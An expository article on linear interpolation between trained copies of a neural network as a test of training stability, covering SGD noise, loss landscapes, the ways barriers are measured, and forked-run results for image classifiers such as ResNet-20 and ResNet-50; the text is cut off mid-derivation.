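# Linear interpolation between trained copies of a neural network as a test of training stability

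## Random data order, loss landscapes and paths between trained networks

Linear interpolation between trained copies of a neural network tests how much chance affects the outcome of training. A researcher copies a network, trains the two copies on the same examples in different random orders, and then creates new networks by averaging the two sets of trained weights in varying proportions, such as nine parts of one to one part of the other, then eight to two. If every mixture performs about as well as the two trained copies, the copies ended in the same region of good solutions, and the order of the examples had little effect on where training led. If the mixtures in the middle perform much worse, the difference in order led the copies to separate regions. The procedure dates from 2019, and Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues named it instability analysis in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the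 Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020).

### How training changes the weights

A neural network is a function with very many adjustable numbers, called weights. An image classifier takes pixels as input and outputs a score for each possible label. ResNet-20, a small classifier common in this literature, has about 274,000 weights, and VGG-16, another classifier, has 14.7 million. Training changes the weights until the outputs fit a set of labelled examples.

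Loss and error both measure how well a network fits a set of examples. The loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the right label a lower score, and the error is the percentage of examples the network labels wrongly. Training reduces the loss because it changes smoothly with small changes in the weights. Researchers mostly report the error on test examples, which are not used in training.

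Nearly all networks train by some form of stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. At each step the algorithm takes a small random group of examples, a mini-batch, and computes the gradient of the loss on that group, which gives the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

new W = W − h · g(W)

Here W stands for all the weights, g(W) for the gradient at W, and h for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Frankle and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, for 63,000 steps with 128 images in each mini-batch. The training set has 50,000 images, so one pass through it, called an epoch, takes about 390 steps. The whole run lasted about 160 epochs. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at each of steps 32,000 and 48,000.

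Chance enters this recipe in two places. The training program shuffles the examples at the start of every epoch, so the make-up and the sequence of the mini-batches differ from run to run. Many recipes also alter each image at random before it enters the network, for instance by flipping it left to right, a practice known as data augmentation. Frankle and colleagues call the two together SGD noise. (The random choice of starting weights is a further source of chance, and their test deliberately holds it fixed.)

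### Why the order of the data matters

Two runs that start from identical weights and use the same examples still end with different weights. Dherin, Avelin and colleagues (2025), in *How iteration composition influences convergence and stability in deep learning*, write out two steps of SGD in both orders, and the reason is visible at once. With mini-batch A first and B second, the weights become

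W − h · g_A(W) − h · g_B(W − h · g_A(W))

and with B first they become

W − h · g_B(W) − h · g_A(W − h · g_B(W)).

In each line, the second gradient is computed after the first step has moved the weights. Suppose a network has one weight, which starts at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The loss on A is ½(w − 1)², with gradient w − 1, and the loss on B is (w + 1)², with gradient 2(w + 1). Training on A and then B moves the weight to 0.1 and then to −0.12. Training on B and then A moves it to −0.2 and then to −0.08. The gap of 0.04 between the final weights is proportional to the square of the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.01 it is 0.0004.

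In the toy example this difference is negligible, because the combined loss of A and B is a single bowl with its bottom at −1/3, and both orders head there. (At a constant learning rate SGD keeps moving around near the bottom, as Dherin and colleagues point out, and settles only if the rate decays.) A bowl-shaped loss like this is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two points on its surface never dips below the surface. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) contrasts convex losses, where the order doesn't affect the final solution, with the non-convex losses of neural networks, where it can change the region in which training converges.

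Common optimizers also make the effect of order larger than the toy example suggests. Momentum and AdamW, both variants of SGD, keep a running average of past gradients, so an early mini-batch in a stretch of training has more time to act on the weights than a late one. Sweeney (2026), in *Optimizer Memory Makes Shuffle Order a First-Order Source of Fine-Tuning Noise*, calculated that over 16 AdamW steps, a gradient's weight in the final result falls from 0.815 for the first mini-batch to 0.100 for the last. The gap between two orders therefore shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate rather than its square. Sweeney notes that reshuffling can average the effect away over a longer run.

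Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that during a "chaotic" phase early in training, even tiny perturbations reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge. This sensitivity faded quickly as training continued.

### The loss landscape

The loss landscape is the loss seen as a function of all the network's weights at once. With two weights, it could be drawn as terrain, with position giving the weights and height giving the loss, and training would move downhill. ResNet-20 has about 274,000 weights, so pictures of its landscape are always slices, which can mislead. *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs* (Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, 2018) plots the loss on the plane through three separately trained networks and shows three isolated regions of low loss. Two other planes through a pair of those networks each show a path of low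 loss connecting the pair.

The shape of the loss landscape affects whether several trained networks can be combined into one by averaging their weights. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes this practice as fast-growing and reports that it produced roughly 30% of the models on a public leaderboard of language models. The average of two networks' weights lies on the straight line between them, so if that line crosses a region of high loss, the merged network can perform poorly even when both original networks perform well.

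Engineers can often prune away 90% of a trained network's weights without losing accuracy if they then train it further, but a network that sparse usually trains poorly from scratch. Frankle and colleagues found that the sparse networks that do train to full accuracy are those whose copies reach the same region of the loss landscape when trained with different SGD noise.

The landscape also matters for reproducing results. Sweeney fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-1B on two different blends of mathematics and code, with 25 random shuffles for each blend, and compared the losses on held-out text. The difference between the blends measured from a single pair of shuffles had the opposite sign to the average difference 16.5% of the time at the smallest learning rate and 43.7% at the largest. Fixing the random seed would make such a comparison repeatable but wouldn't show how much the shuffle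 contributed. The differences in loss were small in absolute terms, so the finding applies to close comparisons.

### Curved paths

Researchers long thought that good solutions lay in separate regions of low loss with high loss between them, and measurements along straight lines seemed to support this. Garipov and colleagues trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights and measured the test error along the line joining each pair. For VGG-16, the error rose to 90% at the middle, the same as random guessing among ten classes. It reached 80% for a 158-layer ResNet and 66% for a wide ResNet.

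Freeman and Bruna (2016) had already given reason to doubt the picture. Their paper, *Topology and Geometry of Half-Rectified Network Optimization*, proved a theorem about networks with one hidden layer (one layer of neurons between input and output). Any two such networks with loss below some level can be joined by a continuous path on which the loss stays below the higher of that level and a bound that shrinks to zero as the layer widens. The bound shrinks at a rate of m^(−1/n) for m neurons and n inputs. With the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit as inputs, doubling the width cuts the bound by less than 0.1%, so the theorem explains little about networks of ordinary size. In experiments, they placed a new network midway between two trained ones, trained it until its loss was low, checked the straight segments on either side, and repeated the process wherever the loss on a segment was still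 too high. This method joined separately trained networks on digit images, CIFAR-10 and next-word prediction, though the CIFAR-10 networks had only modest accuracy.

Two papers in early 2018 extended the result to strong image classifiers. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, used a technique from chemistry that places a chain of points between two networks and moves the points sideways toward lower loss. Between deep networks with different starting weights, the test error along the final path rose by at most 0.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.2 on the harder CIFAR-100. The networks at the two ends were different, since at most 70% of the images they misclassified were the same.

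Garipov and colleagues, working independently, connected two trained networks by a path with only one bend. They fixed the two networks as endpoints and trained the weights at the bend by repeatedly picking a random point on the path and lowering the loss there. Loss and error were nearly constant along the whole path. Such paths are an example of mode connectivity, where a mode is a trained network with low loss. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later joined many separately trained networks through low-loss regions of several dimensions.

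Draxler and colleagues suggest that such paths exist because networks have spare capacity. Suppose two networks differ only in that two neurons have swapped roles. If there is no spare neuron, any gradual change from one arrangement to the other must pass through a network that makes errors. Freeman and Bruna construct a case of this kind. A third neuron can replace one of the pair during the exchange, so the loss never rises.

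Almost all of this evidence comes from classifiers. Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended it to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and to a small contrastive model, which learns to match photographs with captions. They moved one trained network towards another a few layers at a time, retraining a little after each move. Training loss stayed below 0.04 along the diffusion path and peaked at 0.09 along the contrastive one, while the chain method of Draxler and colleagues peaked at 0.17 and 6.69 on the same two models. A failure to find a low-loss path may therefore be due only to the search method, as Freeman and Bruna warned about their own algorithm. However, networks partway along the diffusion path generally produced worse images than those at the ends, although the training loss had hardly changed.

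### Straight paths

A researcher cannot use curved paths to determine whether data order changed the outcome of training. Frankle and colleagues expected a curved path of low loss or error to connect every pair of networks in their study, whether or not the two runs had reached the same part of the loss landscape. A straight path is a stricter requirement, and it needs no search because the two endpoints determine it. Two networks have linear mode connectivity when the loss or error stays low along the whole line between them.

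The first clear example appeared in an appendix to Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, a paper on why large networks perform well on new data. They trained fully connected networks, 1,024 neurons wide, on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. Two networks began with the same random weights but learned from independent samples of the data. Every network on the straight line between the two trained networks had the same test error as the endpoints.

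In the same experiments, the distance between two such solutions grew with the size of the training set, much as their distance from the starting point did, so the weights had not simply stayed close together. The distance grew in the same way when the two runs differed only in the order of the same data. Nagarajan and Kolter concluded that, for a fixed starting point, SGD explores the same basin each time, meaning a region where the loss is low and stays low along straight lines between points.

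Frankle and colleagues knew of only one earlier example of a flat straight path between trained networks, Nagarajan and Kolter's experiment on MNIST. Draxler and colleagues do mention earlier flat straight paths, found by Sagun and co-workers in 2017, but those joined solutions that were close together by construction. The MNIST experiment could not settle much, because MNIST is an easy data set and Nagarajan and Kolter varied which examples the network received, whereas Frankle and colleagues kept the data the same and varied its order and augmentation.

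Interpreting instability analysis depends on both copies starting from the same weights. Garipov's 90% error came from networks with different starting weights. Their neurons need not correspond, and that mismatch can raise the error along a straight line between them regardless of data order. The barrier between two networks is the largest rise in error along the line above the average of the two ends. When both copies start from the same weights, any barrier must come from the SGD noise they received afterwards.

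Dherin and colleagues use "stable" in its more familiar sense, for a loss that settles down instead of oscillating or failing to converge. Frankle and colleagues call a network stable when copies trained under different SGD noise reach the same linearly connected region. A network can train well and still be unstable in their sense. ResNet-20 with its standard settings reached 91.7% accuracy, varying by only about 0.1 points between random starts, but two copies trained with different SGD noise from the first step failed the interpolation test.

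## How the test is run and the barrier calculated

Instability analysis, in the version that Frankle and colleagues introduced, has five steps:

1. Give the network random starting weights and train it for k steps.
2. Copy it.
3. Train both copies to the final step, T, with a different data order and different random augmentations for each. Call the resulting weights W₁ and W₂.
4. For a series of values of α between 0 and 1, build the network with weights αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂ and measure its error.
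5. Take the highest error in the series and subtract the average error of the two trained copies.

Step 4 mixes the two copies by linear interpolation, one weight at a time. If a weight ended at 0.8 in the first copy and 0.2 in the second, the mixture with α = 0.25 sets it to 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35. The mixture at α = 1 is the first copy, and the mixture at α = 0 is the second. The mixtures get no further training, so their error depends only on the final weights of the two copies.

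Step k is the fork step. When k is 0, the copies share only their random starting weights. When k equals T, they are the same finished network, so the instability is zero. Researchers repeat the procedure for many values of k to find how early in training the instability becomes small.

A later fork also gives the copies less time to drift apart, which could by itself lower the instability. Frankle and colleagues checked this with ResNet-20 and VGG-16 by training the copies for the full T steps after the fork, whatever the value of k, and restarting the learning rate schedule from the beginning. The instability was indistinguishable from that of the ordinary procedure, so the shorter training time did not explain their results.

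Copying the weights alone may not be enough, because optimizers such as AdamW also store running averages of past gradients. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, studied small networks that fit their training data long before they perform well on new data. At each fork they restored the weights, the optimizer's averages, and the states of the random-number generator and the data sampling. The branches then differed only in a brief change to how strongly training pulled the weights towards zero. Kwok and colleagues gave both copies the same noise and slightly altered the weights of one. They first confirmed that two unaltered copies ended up identical, which ruled out stray differences from the hardware or software.

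### The formula and the 2% cutoff

Let E(W) be the error of the network with weights W. The instability is

max over α of E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½ [E(W₁) + E(W₂)].

If the two copies have errors of 8.2% and 8.4%, their average error is 8.3%. If the worst mixture has an error of 30%, the instability is 30 − 8.3 = 21.7 percentage points. The instability can't be negative, because the mixtures include the two copies (at α = 1 and α = 0), and the worse copy's error is at least as high as the average.

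Frankle and colleagues used 30 evenly spaced values of α. They ran the test with three random initializations and three data orders for each, and averaged the instability over the nine combinations. They counted a network as stable if its instability was below 2 percentage points, a margin they chose to allow for noise and to match the increases in error that earlier researchers had found along curved paths. For example, the test error still rose slightly on the paths that Draxler and colleagues considered essentially flat. The cutoff is therefore a convention based on earlier measurements rather than theory.

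The two-point margin is generous by some standards. The accuracy of ResNet-20 varies far less between random starts, and Frankle and colleagues allow only 0.2 points when they judge whether a pruned network is as accurate as the full one. A fixed margin also allows a larger relative increase in error on easy tasks than on hard ones. Two extra points would raise ResNet-20's error from 8.3% to 10.3%, about a quarter more mistakes. LeNet, a small network that they trained on MNIST, gets only 1.7% of the test digits wrong, so its mixtures could make twice as many mistakes and still pass. Its error rose by less than one point. The choice of cutoff matters little for a network forked at step 0 whose mixtures do no better than random guessing, but it matters more for the step at which a researcher declares a network stable.

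*Flat oceans* (2026) uses a relative cutoff instead. It tests copies trained with different mini-batch orders and measures the mean squared error, the average squared gap between the network's outputs and their targets. Two copies count as connected if the barrier is less than ten times the average error of the endpoints. A relative cutoff makes sense for networks trained to a tiny loss, because the barrier on almost any path might fall below a fixed threshold. However, it allows the worst mixture to have roughly ten times the loss of the trained copies.

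### Two baselines: the mean and the chord

The formula above subtracts the mean of the two endpoint errors, which is the same number at every α. Many later papers subtract the chord, the straight line drawn between the two endpoint values on a plot of loss against α:

max over α of [ L(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − αL(W₁) − (1 − α)L(W₂) ],

where L is the loss. *REPAIR* (2022), a paper on interpolating between separately trained networks, takes this definition from a 2021 paper by Entezari and co-workers, and Kwok and colleagues use it too.

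Suppose the endpoint losses are 0.1 and 0.3 and the loss rises in a straight line from one to the other. The highest loss is 0.3 and the mean of the endpoints is 0.2, so the barrier above the mean is 0.1. The barrier above the chord is 0, because the loss never leaves the chord. Measuring from the mean therefore gives a barrier equal to half the difference between the endpoint losses, even though the loss between the networks never exceeds that of the worse one.

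Measuring from the mean can also give the lower barrier. This happens, for example, if the endpoints are the same but the loss rises to 0.25 a tenth of the way from the better network to the worse one, and stays at or below the chord everywhere else. The chord is 0.12 at that point, so the barrier above the chord is 0.13. The highest loss on the path is still 0.3, at the worse endpoint, so the barrier above the mean is still 0.1.

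The chord and mean versions of the barrier differ by at most half the gap between the endpoint losses, because the chord is never further than that from the mean. Copies trained with the same recipe usually end with almost the same loss, so Kwok and colleagues treat the two definitions as interchangeable in their experiments. In *BUMP*, Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026) state the mean version only for networks with approximately equal losses. The choice matters more when the endpoints come from different stages of training. Lin and Wang compared networks at the step where each first reached 95% test accuracy, when their losses could be unequal. They chose the chord so that an ordinary difference in loss would not count as a barrier.

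Kwok and colleagues prefer the chord because it follows from the definition of convexity, so a barrier above the chord proves that the loss is not convex on the line between the two networks. A zero barrier doesn't prove that the loss is convex there, because it shows only that the loss stays below one particular chord. Kwok and colleagues acknowledge that they need extra assumptions to conclude from a zero barrier that two networks share a convex basin.

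Other papers vary the baseline further. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026), on mixing two versions of a language model, counts only a rise above the worse of the two endpoints. The resulting barrier is never larger than one measured from the mean or the chord. With endpoint losses of 0.1 and 0.3 and a midpoint loss of 0.28, the barrier is 0 by this method and 0.08 when measured from the chord. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) divides the highest value on the line by the lowest, so a flat path scores 1 and a straight rise from 0.1 to 0.3 scores 3. Because this ratio has no units, it can be used to compare changes in loss with changes in the curvature of the loss along the same line.

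A barrier measured from the endpoint losses can miss a rise if the loss falls first. Suppose the loss is 0.5 at both endpoints, 0.4 at a point on either side of the middle, and 0.48 at the middle. The highest loss is at the endpoints, so the barrier is 0 whether it is measured from their mean or from the chord between them. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (2025) reports paths like this, where accuracy dropped as the loss rose again. Its barrier is measured from the average loss at the low points on the line, which gives 0.08 here and still gives 0 when the loss falls once and then rises.

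Kiss and colleagues found a similar dip in accuracy curves when they matched up the neurons of separately trained ResNet-20 networks, 16 times the usual width, and then interpolated between them. Mixtures of nine tenths one network and one tenth the other were on average 0.18 points more accurate than the nearer endpoint, and accuracy then fell towards the middle. The barrier does not show these gains because it is a single number taken from the worst point.

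### Error or loss, training data or test data

Frankle and colleagues measured barriers in error, while Kwok and colleagues mainly report them in cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. The two measures can disagree. Suppose the trained copies give the right label a probability of 0.99 on every example, so their loss is 0.01, and the middle mixture gives it 0.4, with every other label lower. The mixture still labels everything correctly, so the error barrier is 0, but its loss is 0.92. On a task with two labels, if the probability of the right one falls from 0.51 to 0.49 on every example, the loss barely changes, from 0.67 to 0.71, but every answer becomes wrong. Error is the better guide to whether someone could use the mixture, and loss shows the landscape in more detail.

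Researchers also have to choose whether to measure the barrier on training or test data. Kwok and colleagues use training data because they study the landscape in which training takes place. Frankle and colleagues measured instability on both and found nearly identical values for LeNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-16. For two larger networks trained on ImageNet, a much bigger collection of photographs, instability was slightly higher on the training data at every fork step. Kwok and colleagues also found somewhat larger barriers on training data. They explained that their networks reach almost zero loss on training data but not on test data, so the training loss has more room to rise.

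Two networks can count as linearly connected on test data but not on training data. In one experiment, Lin and Wang trained networks with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights and briefly changed the penalty's strength at different points in training. They measured the barriers without the penalty term. The test-loss barrier between the changed and unchanged networks was close to zero for most of those points, but the training-loss barrier fell sharply only when the change was made late.

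In practice, an interpolated network's error is limited to about that of random guessing, even if the network has lost everything the copies learned. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, this limits the instability to about 82 points, the gap between the copies' 8.3% error and the 90% error of random guessing. Frankle and colleagues point out that the maximum instability rises as the copies improve. If the copies themselves are still guessing, the instability is close to zero whether or not they are in the same basin.

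The ceiling also makes barriers on different data sets hard to compare. To address this, *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity* (Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues, 2023) divides the error barrier by the average test accuracy of the two copies. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 60% in the middle of the line on an easy task, and from 40% to 10% on a hard one. The barrier is 0.3 on both, but the divided barrier is 0.33 on the easy task and 0.75 on the hard one, where the mixture has lost three quarters of its accuracy. The paper uses this version to compare the same architecture on data sets of increasing difficulty. For a single data set, it keeps the mean baseline and gives a barrier below 0.02, the 2-point cutoff as a fraction, as an example of a low one.

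*Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) defines an accuracy barrier that always lies between 0 and 1, where a value near 1 means that the mixture does no better than random guessing. The paper notes that the loss barrier has no upper limit. A mixture that is confidently wrong can have a much higher loss than one that guesses, so a very high loss barrier doesn't necessarily mean more mistakes.

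### A network with two weights

A barrier rules out only one path between two networks, the straight one. Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, illustrate this with a network small enough to draw. It multiplies its input by one weight, a, and then by another, b. If the only training example has input 1 and target 1, the loss is

(ab − 1)².

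The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. These points form two separate curves, one where both weights are positive and one where both are negative.

The trained copies (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both have zero loss. At the midpoint between them, (0, 0), the network outputs 0 and the loss is 1, so the barrier is 1. Every other continuous path between the copies also reaches a loss of 1, because the weight a must pass through zero to get from 1 to −1, and the output there is 0. Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this for multilayer networks without nonlinear functions between layers. Under certain conditions on the data, the zero-loss solutions of a network with l layers form 2^(l−1) separate pieces.

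The copies at (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) also have zero loss. At their midpoint, (1.25, 1.25), the output is 1.5625 and the loss is about 0.32. Both copies lie on the curve b = 1/a, where the loss is exactly zero, so moving along the curve from one copy to the other avoids this barrier. The straight line has a barrier only because it cuts across the bend in the curve.

Moving the copies further apart along the same curve raises the barrier without limit. For (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10), the midpoint loss is about 600, although the zero-loss curve still connects them. Zhao and colleagues prove that this also happens in deep networks with common activation functions for which doubling a neuron's input doubles its output. Multiplying one layer's weights by a positive constant and dividing the next layer's weights by it leaves such a network's outputs unchanged. For any given height, there are two solutions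 joined by a zero-loss path that have a higher barrier on the straight line between them. The proof relies on weights that can grow without limit, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that SGD may reach only a small part of the possible solutions, so it remains open how often two real training runs produce such a barrier.

The last pair is (1, 1) and (1.1, 0.909). The second point is also on the curve, apart from rounding. At the midpoint the output is about 1.002 and the loss is about 0.000005. The curve is nearly straight over such a short distance, so the line between the copies is very close to it.

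The barrier is well above zero for both pairs, (1, 1) with (−1, −1) and (2, 0.5) with (0.5, 2), although only the points in the first pair are cut off from each other. A barrier between two copies of a real network shows that the straight line between them passes through networks that perform worse. To find out whether a curved path avoids these networks, the researcher has to search for one.

### Practical limits

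The studies described here differ in what they measure and how finely they sample the line:

| Study | Quantity | Baseline | Values of α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frankle and colleagues | Test and training error | Mean | 30 |
| Altıntaş and colleagues | Test and training error | Mean | 11 |
| Kwok and colleagues | Mainly training loss | Chord | 11 |
| Kiss and colleagues | Test accuracy | Mean | 25 |
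| Lin and Wang | Test loss | Chord | 51 |

The highest value on a grid can be lower than the true peak, but never higher, since a narrow spike may fall between two points. Draxler and colleagues noted that nobody knows a limit on how steep a neural network's loss may be, or how densely it has to be sampled. For this reason, they evaluated nine extra points between each pair of neighbours on their curved paths. A grid with an even number of evenly spaced points, including both ends, skips the exact middle, where barriers usually peak. With 30 points, the nearest value is about 0.483. *Flat oceans* adds the midpoint to its grid of 30. Leaving out the midpoint changes the height of a smooth, rounded barrier by about 0.1%, so it would matter only for a sharp peak.

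A finer grid adds little computation compared with training. Testing 30 mixtures of ResNet-20 on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images means running the network on 300,000 images, while training one copy for 63,000 steps means running it on about 8 million and computing gradients.

Most of the compute goes into the training runs. Three runs from one starting point can form three pairs, so nine combinations take at least nine runs, and every additional fork step needs new ones. Kwok and colleagues averaged over three runs for networks trained from scratch and two for fine-tuned ones. With so few runs, a network whose instability is close to the cutoff could land on either side of it by chance. Lin and Wang were able to train 239,260 branches from 70 starting runs only because their networks were tiny and their tasks were simple arithmetic puzzles.

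Batch normalization, used in many image classifiers, can complicate the test. It rescales each neuron's activity using averages stored during training, and the mixed averages of two copies may not fit the activity of the mixed network. Correcting them takes an extra pass through data for every mixture. Kwok and colleagues avoided this by switching to layer normalization, which stores no such averages, but this slightly reduced accuracy. Lin and Wang used networks without batch normalization, so they could test the mixtures directly.

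## Forked training runs and the point at which image classifiers become stable

The first large set of forked runs covered five image classifiers. Frankle and colleagues trained LeNet on MNIST, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, and the larger ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 on ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They used training recipes from reference code and earlier papers, so the results apply to networks trained in the ordinary way. They forked each network at its random starting weights and at a series of later training steps.

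### Forks at step 0

Only LeNet was stable when forked at step 0. For the other four networks, the error midway between the two trained copies was as high as random guessing would give (90% for ten classes, 99.9% for a thousand) on both training and test images. The copies themselves were good classifiers (ResNet-50 ends training with a test error of about 24%), and their training had differed only in SGD noise.

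Frankle and colleagues concluded that larger-scale image classifiers are in general unstable at initialization. "Scale" can't mean the number of weights, because LeNet, with about 266,000 weights, passed the test, while ResNet-20, with about 274,000, failed it as badly as a network can. The two networks differ in design, depth and the difficulty of their data.

Altıntaş and colleagues tried to separate these differences by starting from a simple network and changing one thing at a time. Their base was a fully connected network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST with SGD. Copies forked at step 0 stayed connected, with a test-error barrier of 0.05 points. They then replaced the hidden layer with a convolutional one, the kind that makes up most of ResNet-20 and VGG-16. Each neuron in a convolutional layer receives only a small patch of the image, and neurons at different positions share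 weights. Restricting the neurons to patches left the copies connected, but sharing the weights as well raised the barrier. Adding hidden layers also raised it, as did using harder data, from MNIST through CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 to a reduced version of ImageNet.

Frankle and colleagues trained LeNet as a shallow, fully connected network on the easiest of these data sets, so every factor on that list was in its favour. The fully connected MNIST networks in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, were also connected when forked from their random starting weights. It is unclear how much each factor contributes to the failure of ResNet-20, because the simplified networks change one factor at a time and ResNet-20 combines them all.

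### The fork step at which each network became stable

Test instability fell for every network as the fork moved later, and it dropped below the two-point cutoff well before the end of training.

| Network | Data set | Stable when forked at | Share of training | Test error at the fork | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | step 0 | 0% | about 90% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | step 2,000 of 63,000 | 3% | about 25% | 8.3% |
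| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | step 1,000 of 63,000 | 1.5% | about 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | epoch 18 of 90 | 20% | about 55% | 24% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | epoch 28 | 16% | about 33% | 22% |

Frankle and colleagues could test only some fork steps, so the true crossing may lie a little before the one listed.

How early in training these networks become stable varies widely. ResNet-20 becomes stable after 2,000 steps, which is about five passes through CIFAR-10, or 256,000 images. ResNet-50 takes 18 epochs on ImageNet, or about 23 million images, roughly 90 times as many. The ImageNet networks also needed a larger share of their training to become stable, so the number of epochs that suffices for CIFAR-10 is a poor guide for harder tasks.

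LeNet, ResNet-20 and VGG-16 became stable at the same steps on training images as on test images. ResNet-50 became stable later on training images. Inception-v3 did not become stable on them at any fork step that Frankle and colleagues tried, although its barrier fell as the fork step increased. Their statement that every network becomes stable early therefore holds for test error, but their results don't establish it for training error.

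Later researchers have used these numbers to produce connected networks. In *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, the VGG-16 and ResNet-20 pairs forked after 5 of 160 epochs, and the ResNet-50 pairs on the reduced ImageNet forked after 14 of 90. The ResNet-50 pairs therefore forked 16% of the way through training, close to the 20% that Frankle and colleagues found on the full data set.

### Ruling out shorter training

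Copies that fork late train separately for fewer steps, and they miss some of the steps at a high learning rate, which move the weights furthest. Copies of ResNet-20 forked at step 2,000 share only 3% of their training, but copies forked at step 32,000, when the learning rate first drops, would share half of it and take no separate steps at the highest rate. Copies forked that late might end up connected only because they had little chance to diverge.

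In the control, each copy trains for the full length with a restarted learning-rate schedule, which removes both differences. The instability did not change, so neither the remaining training time nor the missed high-rate steps can explain why the barrier falls as the fork moves later. Late and early forks must therefore differ in something the copies inherit.

Frankle and colleagues report this control only for the two CIFAR-10 networks. The case for ResNet-50 is weaker but still has some support. Copies forked at epoch 18 have 80% of training left, including 12 epochs at the full learning rate before its first drop at epoch 30.

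### How much training remains at the stable fork

Any network forked one step before the end of training would be stable, so finding stability there would be uninformative. Frankle and colleagues therefore checked how close their networks were to fully trained at the fork points in the table.

At step 2,000, ResNet-20 still had about three times its final test error. Its training error was about the same as its test error, so it was mislabelling roughly a quarter of the training images, all of which it later learned to label correctly. The copies did all of this remaining learning on differently ordered data and still ended up in the same region. ResNet-50 had more than twice its final error at the fork. Inception-v3 was the furthest along, with an error of 33% at the fork and 22% at the end of training.

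The distances between sets of weights support the same conclusion for the smaller networks. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights. ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were closer to their random starting weights than to their final weights when they became stable. The ImageNet networks were already closer to their final weights, and they moved little farther from their starting weights after that. These two networks may move more slowly later in training, which would make their stability somewhat less surprising.

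Stable copies also ended far apart. For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, the distance between two copies forked at the stable step was more than half the distance that the network travels during training. The fraction was about half for Inception-v3 and about a quarter for ResNet-50. If both copies finish at the same distance from the starting weights, a gap of half that distance means that their directions from the starting weights differ by about 29 degrees. Networks on the line between two stable copies have nearly the same test error as the copies, so the low-error region is wide in at least that direction.

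The distance between the trained copies doesn't show when a network becomes stable. In the unpruned networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, it shrank by about the same amount each time the fork step was multiplied by ten, with no sudden change at the step where the barrier disappeared.

For ResNet-20 and VGG-16, Frankle and colleagues also interpolated between the copies after every epoch, not only at the end. Copies forked at step 0 separated quickly, and their instability rose as their own errors fell. With later forks, instability grew more slowly, and copies forked at step 2,000 were generally stable at every later epoch. A low barrier is expected just after a fork, when the copies have barely moved, but these copies stayed connected through tens of thousands of further steps and both drops in the learning rate, rather than separating and meeting again in the same region at the end.

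### A chaotic phase followed by a stable one

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* as part of a broader study of training. They call the network before the fork the parent and its copies the children, and trained the children for as many epochs as the parent. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the barrier between children fell close to zero when the fork came two to five epochs into training.

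Fort and colleagues, like Frankle and colleagues, lowered the learning rate in stages, which can by itself make a network settle. They therefore also trained parents and children for 200 epochs at a constant rate of 0.1, and the barrier still vanished for forks made after the first few epochs. Together with the full-length control, this result makes it hard to attribute stability to the learning rate schedule.

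The same pattern appeared in a wider ResNet, a plain six-layer convolutional network, and a ResNet-20 that had no batch normalization and was trained with Adam, a variant of SGD that adjusts the step size for each weight. The ResNet-20 is a useful check because it has no stored averages whose mismatch could have caused its early barriers.

Fort and colleagues mostly put the transition at two to three epochs, but they give about one epoch when describing several of their networks and about ten when describing all of them. The spread probably reflects how close to zero the barrier has to be, since the barrier falls steeply at first and may then take longer to disappear. Frankle and colleagues used a fixed cutoff and found a time within this range, about five epochs for ResNet-20.

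Fort and colleagues propose that the low-loss region consists of many wide basins that meet in narrower places. A curved path can pass from one basin to another through such a place, while a straight line between them usually crosses high loss. In this picture, early training is chaotic in that small differences in SGD noise decide which basin a network ends in. After this phase, noise only moves the network around inside its basin. To illustrate this, they plotted the test error on the plane through a parent at the fork and its two trained children. After an early fork the children lay in separate basins, and after a late fork they lay in the same one.

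They also suggest why a network might leave a basin early on but not later. Take a single weight w whose loss is ½λw², a bowl with curvature λ. The gradient is λw, so one step of gradient descent with learning rate h gives

new w = w − hλw = (1 − hλ)w.

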